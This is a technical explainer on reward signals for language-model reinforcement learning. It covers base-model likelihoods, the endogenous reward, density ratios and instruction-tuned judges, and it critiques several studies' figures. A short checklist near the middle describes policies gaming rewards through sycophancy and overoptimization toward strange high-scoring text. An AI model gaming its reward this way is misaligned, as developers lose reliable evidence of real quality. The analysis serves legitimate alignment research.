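# Base-Model Likelihoods and Instruction-Tuned Judges as Reward Signals

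## Two ways to get a reward from a pretrained model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting a neural network until it predicts each next word well across a very large body of text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the model under training the policy. For arithmetic or code, a short program can check the answer and assign the reward. No such program exists for essays or advice, so developers often pay people to compare responses and train a separate reward model on their choices.

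A pretrained model can supply the reward instead, in two ways. A likelihood reward uses the probability the model assigns to a text, treating more probable text as better. A judge reward prompts the model with a question, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better, and uses the output as the score. Likelihood rewards usually come from base models, which have only been pretrained, and judge rewards from instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to answer requests. This pairing isn't required, and treating it as fixed has caused a fair amount of confusion in the research.

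### The log-probability of a text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and pretraining raises the probability of the token that really came next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole. The product soon becomes too small to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

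$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates generation with the phrase "The color of the sky", which a model extends with "is" and then "blue". Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.5 and then "blue" a probability of 0.4. The two-token continuation has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61.

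No probability exceeds 1, so each extra token lowers the total log-probability or leaves it unchanged. Long texts therefore get low log-probabilities whatever their quality. Some methods divide by the number of tokens, which can reverse a ranking. Ten tokens at 0.5 each sum to −6.9 and thirty tokens at 0.7 each sum to −10.7, so the sum favours the short response. The per-token averages are −0.69 and −0.36, which favour the long one. The choice matters less if the scored text is a reference answer (a known good answer from the dataset), because every attempt at a question is then scored on the same text, and dividing by its length only changes how much weight each question carries. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) test both versions in this setting. They also point out that the calculation takes a single pass of the model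 over the answer, without generating one.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on example requests and good replies. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) explains that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both maximize the likelihood of the training text and differ mainly in which text they use. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning on preferences or other rewards, which uses a different training rule.

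This affects what a probability means. In a base model, a high probability means roughly that such text often follows such a prompt in ordinary writing. After supervised fine-tuning, it means that the people who wrote the demonstrations would plausibly have replied that way. After reinforcement learning, it no longer estimates how often people would write such text, because the training has moved probability towards whatever earned reward.

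*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) lists the tokens to which base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma models give the highest log-probabilities. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" rank near the top for the base models but do not appear in the tuned models' lists. The comparison is qualitative, and the base models received a more minimal prompt, which may account for part of the difference. Tuning also makes a model more likely to answer a question usefully. A base model may instead continue with another question, which is a problem when we want a verdict from it. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about real-world distributions, tuned models matched or beat their base versions in every model family, and on a number of tasks the score rose from zero.

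### How reinforcement learning uses the reward

In the simplest method the policy samples a response, and the update pushes up the log-probability of that response in proportion to its reward. Any reward that a pretrained model supplies is only a stand-in for quality, so developers commonly add a cost for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For each prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ then maximizes

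$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes disagreement. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. When $\beta$ is small, even slight errors in the reward can therefore change the policy substantially.

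Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Clipping limits the size of each step, and the KL penalty still applies. As *FIPO* (2026) notes, every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed.

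Suppose a judge gives four responses 8, 6, 6 and 4 points. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Log-probabilities of −40, −42, −42 and −44 give the same advantages, because this normalization removes differences in offset and scale. It is therefore easy to swap a judge for a likelihood in the same training code, but the two kinds of score behave differently. A judge that rates in whole points will often give every response in a group the same score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that when any reward ties in this way, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, even if all its responses are wrong. Log-probabilities hardly ever tie, but dividing by the spread can turn a trivial difference between near-equal responses into a full-sized training signal.

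### Preference accuracy and the Bradley-Terry model

One can check a reward against existing human preferences before training on it. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response people preferred. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward ranks the preferred response higher, and random guessing gets 50% on average.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to numerical scores. It takes the probability that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$ to be

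$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so that equal scores give 0.5 and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Developers train conventional reward models by choosing the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable under this formula.

Suppose the human-preferred response outscores the other by 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 and 3.0 points in four pairs. The reward ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Under Bradley-Terry, these margins imply probabilities of 0.73, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.95 for the human choices, but accuracy counts the leads of 0.2 and 3.0 equally. Sun and van der Schaar observe that the order of the scores matters more than their size when picking the best of several responses. Accuracy is therefore close to the right measure for that use. GRPO also depends on the spacing of the rewards within a group, which determines how strongly training raises or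 lowers the probability of each response, and a reward that ranks responses well can still get this spacing wrong.

### Which model scores, and how the score is read

A reward of this kind is defined by which model does the scoring and how the score is extracted from it. Each choice has two options, and published work includes all four combinations.

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) derives an "endogenous reward" from a model's own token probabilities. In its training run, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores mathematical solutions this way. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) applies a corrected version of the method to creative and professional writing, but its main scorer is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further fine-tuned on good prose. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) gets verdicts from pretrained models by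 showing them a question and a proposed answer, adding the words "I think this Claim is", and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The resulting labels can then train a reward model. In the most familiar method, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses as a baseline, a judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the rating is rescaled to between 0 and 1 to give the reward.

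| Scoring model | Likelihood of a text | Verdict on a text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Li and colleagues, training run: Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores a solution from its token probabilities | Wen and colleagues: a pretrained model completes a sentence with "True" or "False" |
| Instruction-tuned | Wang and colleagues: a further-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores a piece of writing from its token probabilities | *Rubrics as Rewards*, baseline: a judge gives 1 to 10 points |

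Both methods can use token probabilities, which makes them easy to confuse. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses "probability-based" for both the probability of the word "yes" after a question about quality and the comparison of two responses by their own likelihoods. The probability of "yes" is a verdict with a confidence attached and depends on how the question is worded, whereas the likelihood of a response involves no question about quality.

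The comparison most readers care about runs across the diagonal of the table, from base-model likelihoods to tuned judges. Write $A(m,s)$ for the preference accuracy of model $m$ under reading $s$. Then

$$A(\text{base, likelihood})-A(\text{tuned, verdict})$$
$$=\big(A(\text{base, likelihood})-A(\text{tuned, likelihood})\big)+\big(A(\text{tuned, likelihood})-A(\text{tuned, verdict})\big).$$

An experiment can measure the last difference by keeping the tuned model fixed and changing only how the reward is read from it. This doesn't show how replacing the tuned model with a base model would affect likelihoods, which could become better or worse as rewards.

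The main accuracy test in Li and colleagues is an experiment of this sort. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplies both the likelihood scores and the competing verdicts, so the test compares two ways of getting a reward without changing the model. But the paper calls this instruction-tuned model "the base model", and its abstract uses "base" for models that are either pretrained or supervised fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues also call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their base. In both papers, "base" means the starting model. A reader who takes it to mean "pretrained only" will wrongly attribute tuned models' results to pretrained models.

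The comparison with commercial chat models in Wen and colleagues has a different problem. It compares a pretrained model, combined with a search for mutually consistent labels, to a chat model that answers each question zero-shot, so a gap between them could come from the model or from the search. Studies also differ in whether the scorer changes during training. Li and colleagues freeze it, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues compute the probability of the reference answer with the policy itself, so the scorer changes with every update.

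### What each kind of reward requires

The practical requirements often settle the choice before any question of quality comes up.

- Scoring a response by its likelihood takes the log-probability of every token in a text that the user supplies. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute this in one pass.
- A log-ratio reward, the difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same response, takes that access twice over. The models should also split text into the same tokens if the comparison is to run token by token. Wang and colleagues use one model before and after fine-tuning, which takes care of this.
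- Scoring by a reference answer needs a dataset with a good answer to each prompt. It does not need a program that can tell whether a new answer is correct, so it extends to long proofs and explanations.
- A verdict from a base model needs the base checkpoint, meaning the saved weights from before instruction tuning, and a prompt that makes the verdict the natural next word. Worked examples help a great deal: Wen and colleagues start their search from a handful of randomly labelled ones, often eight, because with none the model performs close to chance.
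- A written verdict from a tuned judge needs only a judging prompt and the text that comes back. Reading the judge's confidence as well requires the probability of the verdict token.

Some open-weight models have no public base checkpoint. According to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Microsoft released Phi-4 without one, citing safety concerns.

Hosted models can be more restrictive still. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* stated that the model does not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities from models in the GPT-6 family only when reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Even on the three models that have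 it, log-probabilities cover only the tokens that the model itself writes, so a developer can measure the model's confidence in a "yes" but cannot score an essay written by someone else. Verdicts became easier to get in bulk in October, when OpenAI launched the Decisions API, a service on GPT-6 Luna that returns typed answers about text and images and accepts up to 400 questions per request. A team that wants GPT-6 Astra to score its policy can therefore get a written verdict but no probabilities, and will generally need open weights for a likelihood reward.

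### Four questions to ask of any such reward

1. How accurate is it? Preference accuracy gives a first answer, provided that the pairs resemble the responses the policy will write and the labels deserve trust. Wen and colleagues, for example, take the majority of four human labels as the truth when they test judgements of helpfulness.
2. How sensitive is it to wording? A likelihood changes when a response makes the same point in rarer words. A verdict can change with the phrasing of the judging prompt or the order in which two responses appear.
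3. Does it reward sycophancy, which is agreement with what the user has said regardless of whether the user is right? A judge may see the user's opinion in the conversation it rates. A likelihood reward is exposed too, because the probability of a response depends on everything in the prompt.
4. What happens under overoptimization, when training keeps raising the reward after real quality has stopped improving? A test on a fixed set of pairs cannot answer this. As Pan and colleagues explain, a policy in training moves towards text ever further from anything on which the scorer learned, and high accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence about the strange ones that a policy finds when it searches for a high score.

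## Scoring a response by its own likelihood

The most direct likelihood reward needs no judging prompt. One pass of the scoring model over the prompt and a finished response gives a log-probability for each token. Only the response's tokens count, since the prompt is the same for every response. The three main ways to combine these log-probabilities into a score are the sum, the per-token mean, and the log-ratio, which is the sum minus the same response's sum under a second model, called the reference.

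### Sum, mean and log-ratio

Suppose response A has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2, and response B has 40 tokens with an average of −0.6. A reference model gives A a total log-probability of −13 and B a total of −30.

| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −12 | −24 | A |
| Per-token mean | −1.2 | −0.6 | B |
| Log-ratio to the reference | −12 + 13 = 1 | −24 + 30 = 6 | B |

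The sum favours A only because B has four times as many tokens. The mean corrects for length but is easy to inflate. Adding a stock closing of 20 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.1, lowers A's sum only from −12 to −14 but raises its mean from −1.2 to −0.47, above B's. The closing hardly affects the log-ratio if both models predict it equally well, because its log-probabilities under the two models cancel.

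In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared the sum of log-probabilities with a log-ratio as the reward in training. They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning, taking the reward from the fine-tuned model's probabilities. The log-ratio compared these with the probabilities from a checkpoint saved halfway through the fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged each resulting model against the fine-tuned model it started from, so a 50% win rate means no change. With plain log-probabilities as the reward, the win rate was below 50% in 11 of 12 comparisons (four models on three benchmarks), and fell to 40.3% in one. With the log-ratio, it was between 55% and 67% in every comparison.

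Their explanation is that log-probabilities are never positive, so a policy can raise its total by stopping early. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include a run using the per-token mean. The halfway checkpoint also cancels whatever the model had already learned by that point, so length may account for only part of the difference.

A log-ratio can even favour long responses. When the responses come from the model in the numerator, the expected log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer responses tend to accumulate more reward. In the example, B averages 0.15 per token and A averages 0.10, but B's greater length widens the gap to 6 against 1 in total reward.

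### The endogenous reward

Li and colleagues offer a reason why a probable response should be a good one. They derive their endogenous reward from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, rather than starting from a reward and looking for good behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

The derivation treats writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_h$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_h$ is the next token. At each state a language model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f$ into probabilities, with a temperature $\alpha$ that is usually 1:

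$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(f(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(f(s,a')/\alpha)}.$$

Reinforcement learning has a formula of the same form. A soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ gives the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. "Soft" means the total includes a bonus for keeping later choices varied. With this bonus, the optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$.

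Inverse soft Q-learning, a method from 2021, fits a Q-function to an expert's recorded actions. It maximizes the following quantity, summed over the data:

$$Q(s_h,a_h)-\alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp(Q(s_h,a)/\alpha).$$

This equals $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the expert's token under a softmax over $Q$. Maximizing it is therefore the same task as next-token prediction. The logits of a model that has already completed that task solve the inverse problem, so they can serve as $Q$ without further training.

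The next step turns $Q$ into a reward for each token. Define the soft value of a state as $V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, which is the total available before the next choice. The softmax formula then rearranges to $Q(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$. The inverse soft Bellman operator finds the reward for the current token by taking the total for that choice and subtracting what is still to come:

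$$r(s_h,a_h)=Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})=\alpha\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1}).$$

When these rewards are added along a response of $H$ tokens, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is a telescoping sum. With the value after the last token set to zero, only the first value survives:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(s_1).$$

The first state $s_1$ is just the prompt, so $V(s_1)$ is the same for every response to that prompt. For two responses the difference in reward is

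$$r(A)-r(B)=\alpha\big(\log\pi(A\mid x)-\log\pi(B\mid x)\big).$$

The endogenous reward therefore ranks whole responses exactly as the summed log-probability does, with the same bias toward short ones. It puts A first in the earlier example.

A two-token example shows the cancellation. In the previous section, "is" had a probability of 0.5 and "blue" then had a probability of 0.4. Suppose the soft value is 3 before "is" and 5 before "blue", with $\alpha=1$. The token rewards are −0.69 + 3 − 5 = −2.69 and −0.92 + 5 = 4.08. They sum to 1.39, which is the total log-probability, −1.61, plus the first soft value, 3. If the second soft value is 15 instead of 5, the token rewards become −12.69 and 14.08, but the sum is still 1.39. This matters because next-token training does not determine $V$. Adding the same constant to every logit at one position changes $V$ there without changing any probabilities.

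Li, Vu and colleagues independently proved the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, in the case where every token's reward counts equally.

Li and colleagues also present a judge's verdict as a special case of their formula. If the prompt contains a question, a response and "Is the answer correct?", the one-token continuation "Yes" has a reward of $\alpha$ times its log-probability. The derivation supports comparing "Yes" with "No" after the same prompt, but not comparing the "Yes" scores of two different responses. Each response is now part of the prompt, so $V(s_1)$ differs between them and does not cancel.

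### What the derivation assumes

Pan and colleagues state that the result requires the training data to be near-optimal demonstrations by an expert. Demonstrations collected for fine-tuning might come close, but web text includes errors, spam and bad advice, and nobody selected it as an example of how to answer. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe pretraining data as less optimal and less representative of preferred behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they say that any model trained on next-token prediction contains a generalist reward model.

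A good fit to the data doesn't show that the expert was good. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of a policy always solves the inverse problem for that policy and differs from the underlying reward only by value terms like those above. The proof doesn't require the behaviour to be good, so a corpus of confidently wrong answers would produce a reward that explains the corpus perfectly and favours confidently wrong answers.

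The theory also makes a strong claim about preferences. It combines the expert assumption with the Bradley-Terry model, and with $\alpha=1$ this gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\pi_E(A\mid x)}{\pi_E(A\mid x)+\pi_E(B\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. If the expert writes one response three times as often as another, people should prefer it 75% of the time. Applied to the example, log-probabilities of −12 and −24 would imply that people prefer A with probability 0.999994. Most of that confidence comes from A having 10 tokens and B having 40.

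Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the reward's preference probabilities can be from the expert's. The gap is at most

$$\frac{\alpha H\varepsilon}{2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any context. With $\alpha=1$, a response of 500 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 2.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem says nothing in this case. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 at that length, $\varepsilon$ would have to be under 0.0004, which means matching every one of the expert's token probabilities to within about 0.04%. A single badly estimated token in some obscure context is enough to break the guarantee.

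A second theorem concerns training. Imitation errors can compound, because one odd token creates a context that the expert would not have produced, where further errors are more likely. Li and colleagues show that a model trained to predict the next token falls short of the expert by an amount whose upper bound grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. After reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, the bound grows only as $H\varepsilon$. This is a better guarantee, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that the shortfall is smaller in practice.

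The theorem also describes the policy that maximizes the reward with no KL penalty. Since the reward is the log-probability plus a constant, this policy always outputs the most probable response to a prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that a second round would bring no gain, because the policy is already optimal for any reward extracted from it.

A KL penalty makes the process gradual but doesn't change its direction. Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the scoring model, the KL reference is the same copy, and both $\alpha$ and the KL coefficient are 1. Two responses with probabilities in the ratio 2:1 end up at 4:1. A second round, with the new policy as scorer and reference, takes them to 16:1. The order never changes, so the training adds no information about which response is better. Training a model on its own likelihood can only shift probability toward responses it was already likely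 to write, which is one source of the triviality bias discussed later.

### Accuracy of the endogenous reward

The experiments did not use the telescoping sum. Li and colleagues reason that earlier tokens influence everything after them, so their score gives early tokens more weight:

$$\hat r(y)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max(\gamma^{h-1},b)\,r(s_h,a_h).$$

They set $\gamma=0.93$ with a floor of $b=0.03$ on one benchmark, and $\gamma=0.95$ with no floor on another benchmark and in training.

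Discounting limits the penalty for length. If every token in the earlier example had its response's average log-probability, then with $\gamma=0.95$ the log-probability part of the score would be about −9.6 for A and −10.5 for B, and A's lead would shrink from 12 to less than 1.

Discounting also stops the value terms from cancelling. In the two-token example, discounting the second token by 0.95 gives a total of 1.19 when the middle value is 5 and 0.69 when it is 15, with the same probabilities in both cases. Two models with identical probabilities can therefore give different scores, so the proof that the reward ranks by log-probability no longer applies. The accuracies below are evidence about a discounted score inspired by the theory.

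The main test used RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in chat, mathematics, code and safety. Its hard split pairs a correct, plainly written answer with a wrong answer that is longer or more polished. The endogenous reward and the judges all used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One judge assessed whether a single response was good, and the other assessed whether the second of two responses was better. The table also includes Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the four conventional reward models the paper lists, all trained on preferences.

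| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Endogenous reward | Judge, one response | Judge, two responses | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 60.1 | 55.1 | 69.5 |
| Math | 56.7 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Code | 53.2 | 36.8 | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 95.7 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 89.0 |
| Normal | 74.4 | 65.3 | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
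| Average | 70.2 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 70.1 |

The endogenous reward beat the better judge by 5.6 points on average, mostly because of its lead on chat. The judge was slightly ahead on mathematics. On the hard split, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, about chance, and the judge scored 57.8%. Three of the four trained reward models scored even lower on that split, so likelihoods are not the only reward signal that fails when style and correctness conflict. The endogenous reward's 0.1-point lead over Skywork is too small to mean much, particularly since the discount settings differed between benchmarks.

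The paper also tested a judge that scores responses from 1 to 10. The judge's reported average of 44.2 matches neither the mean of its subject scores (40.9) nor the mean of its difficulty scores (53.1), so its figures are not reliable. For the other methods, the reported average is the mean of the scores at the three difficulty levels. Averaging the four subject scores instead gives about 71 for the endogenous reward and 60 for the better judge, which widens the gap between them.

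The scorer was a tuned model, so these results don't show how accurate base-model likelihoods are. The judges also had to reply with only "YES", "NO" or a number, without first working through a mathematical solution.

On Multifaceted-Bench, where each prompt comes with an instruction describing a particular user's preferences, the lead was smaller. The endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best judge, which was now the one that compared two responses. The gap ranged from 0.3 points on prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, to 6.9 points on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models.

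Li and colleagues also measured how much the score depends on the text before the response. On a dataset of preferences from four fields, they varied the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The reward matched 72.1% of the entertainment preferences with the entertainment prompt, 51.2% with the business prompt, and 36.1% with the prompt for literature and art. Accuracy on academic preferences ranged from 30.4% to 76.9%, depending on the prompt. When accuracy is below 50%, the reward scores the response that people rejected higher more often than not. Li and colleagues present the result as evidence that users can steer the reward with instructions, which is fair, but a badly matched instruction can also reverse it.

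In an earlier, less encouraging test, Wulfmeier and colleagues extracted rewards from models trained by ordinary likelihood on summarization, translation and school mathematics. The rank correlations between these rewards and standard quality measures were between −0.05 and 0.04. Rewards from a form of inverse soft Q-learning that also trained on the model's own outputs reached correlations of 0.17 on mathematics and up to 0.65 on summarization.

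These models had learned from curated task data, where the expert assumption is most plausible, so the near-zero correlations count against the theory. But they are weaker evidence about how well the score ranks responses to the same prompt. The correlations cover whole validation sets, and some prompts make every response improbable. A score can therefore fail to compare responses across prompts and still pick the better of two responses to the same prompt.

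### Training on the model's own likelihood

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model, on its own endogenous reward. They used GRPO on problems from the MATH dataset, with a frozen copy of the model as the scorer and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
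| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

It is hard to tell what the model learned. The evaluation gave the pretrained model its questions in a chat template, and in the sample answer from before training, the model switches to Python code and then makes up the program's output. The sample from after training is a short, direct solution. A model can gain several points just by dropping such habits, without getting better at mathematics. A run with random rewards, or with a reward for tidy formatting alone, would help show whether the model's mathematics improved, but the paper compares the trained model only with its starting point.

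The discount makes the result more surprising. With $\gamma=0.95$ and no floor, the first 50 tokens of a long solution carry 92% of the total weight, so the reward depended mainly on how the solution began and hardly at all on whether it reached the right answer.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LC-ERD* that the endogenous reward has a "mimetic bias", meaning that it follows what is statistically likely even where that is logically wrong. In their comparison on Qwen2.5-72B, training on the endogenous reward raised success on MATH from 46.2% to 53.9%, and their own method reached 65.2%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the text and table give different gains on the hardest problems (18.1 and 19.6 points). Their method also builds its reward from sampled solutions that pass a final check, which adds information about correctness that a likelihood lacks, so the gap between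 the methods does not measure how much mimetic bias reduces success.

### Contrasting a stronger model with a weaker one

A log-ratio can avoid part of the expert problem. The probability of a response reflects its grammar, topic and length as well as its quality. If two models have the same pretraining but one has since learned to give better answers, subtracting their log-probabilities should remove much of what they share and leave the effect of the later training.

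Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CDR*, tested this idea under the name customized density ratios:

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x).$$

The study used 10 models from the Llama-3-8B family and 11 from the Mistral-7B family. Some were base models, some had only supervised fine-tuning, and others had further training on preferences. Each model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat quality, was the estimate of how closely its behaviour matched what people want. The study then measured how well 221 pairings of these models ranked the responses in RewardBench, a set of pairs with human-verified labels.

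Accuracy rose with the gap between the two models and was near 50% when the gap was close to zero. The 221 pairings make the correlation look somewhat more impressive than it is. Since 221 is 10 × 10 plus 11 × 11, the total appears to include every pair in both orders. Swapping the two models reverses every ranking, so half of the pattern would follow from the other half.

More detailed tests used three models from the Mistral-7B family: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version trained further by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

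| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO over fine-tuned | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over fine-tuned, with category prompts | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | 95.3 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 85.2 |

When Xu and colleagues gave the DPO model the same instructions and asked it for verdicts, its accuracy was about 50%. A model that was useless as a judge could still help rank responses through its probabilities. This supports likelihoods more strongly than the RM-Bench result does, although the log-ratio also used a second model.

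The category prompts raised the score from 77.2% to 82.6%. For each question, a separate model chose an instruction written for an area such as safety or mathematics and code, and the two scoring models read that instruction before scoring the response. Some of these prompts showed a good and a bad answer to an example question, then presented the response to be scored as coming from a "Good Assistant". Xu and colleagues wrote the instructions for RewardBench's own categories, so 82.6% probably overstates how well the method would do on unfamiliar material, and 77.2% is a safer guide.

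A wider gap between the two models does not always help. Replacing the fine-tuned model with the weaker base model in the denominator lowered overall accuracy from 77.2% to about 72%, and accuracy on safety from 82.4% to 62.8%. The DPO model differs from the fine-tuned model mainly in preference training. It also differs from the base model in everything that ordinary fine-tuning changed, such as format and tone, and these differences may have obscured the signal about safety.

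The method needs no new training, but its best results rely on human or AI preferences already collected for DPO. The ratio of the fine-tuned model's likelihood to the base model's is a fairer test of what demonstrations alone provide, and it scores 52.8% on safety, barely better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt. They paired the highest-scoring response with a random one of similar length and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that can correct for length, the model's length-controlled win rate started at 22.9%. Scoring with the ratio of fine-tuned to base raised it only to 23.3%, while the ratio of DPO to fine-tuned raised it to 39.9%, or 40.7% with category prompts. Using the safety prompt for every question made the responses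 about 50% longer than the starting model's. This gave a raw win rate of 44.7% but a length-controlled rate of 30.0%.

The ratio of the fine-tuned model's likelihood to the base model's can work better as a reward when it is used to train the fine-tuned model itself. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on demonstrations, then used the ratio as the reward for reinforcement learning on new prompts. The average score on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, mathematics, science questions and chat, rose from 30.0 to 32.4. On Llama-3-8B, instruction-following accuracy rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with only 31.1% when the reward came from a separate model trained on preferences.

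The different starting points may explain why this ratio helped here but did so little for Xu and colleagues. The ratio rewards a model for moving in the same direction as fine-tuning, and a model that has just started in that direction can still go further. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been trained much more extensively, so it could learn little from a contrast between two weaker models.

Response length accounts for some of the gain in chat. Mistral's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues tried assigning the log-ratio token by token and found that response length degenerated. Their main method instead gives the summed log-ratio as a single reward at the end of the response. They add that poor demonstrations or overfitting during fine-tuning make the reward less reliable on new prompts,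 and that a small pretrained model such as Phi-2 may not generalize well enough to provide a useful reward.

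## Scoring a response by the likelihood of a known answer or a reply

When a policy trains on its own likelihood, the reward contains no information from outside the model. One remedy is to score the likelihood of a second text placed after the response. That text can be a reference answer from the dataset, so that the reward measures how well the policy's reasoning leads to a known result. It can also be a remark that a pleased or annoyed user might make next.

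### Turning the probability of an answer into a reward

The policy reads a question $x$ and writes some reasoning $z$. The training code then puts the reference answer $a^*$ where the policy's own answer would go and computes its probability. Three simple rewards follow, namely the probability of the whole answer, the mean probability of its tokens, and the log-probability:

$$r_{\text{prob}}=\pi(a^*\mid x,z),\qquad r_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t}\pi(a^*_t\mid x,z,a^*_{<t}),\qquad r_{\log}=\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z).$$

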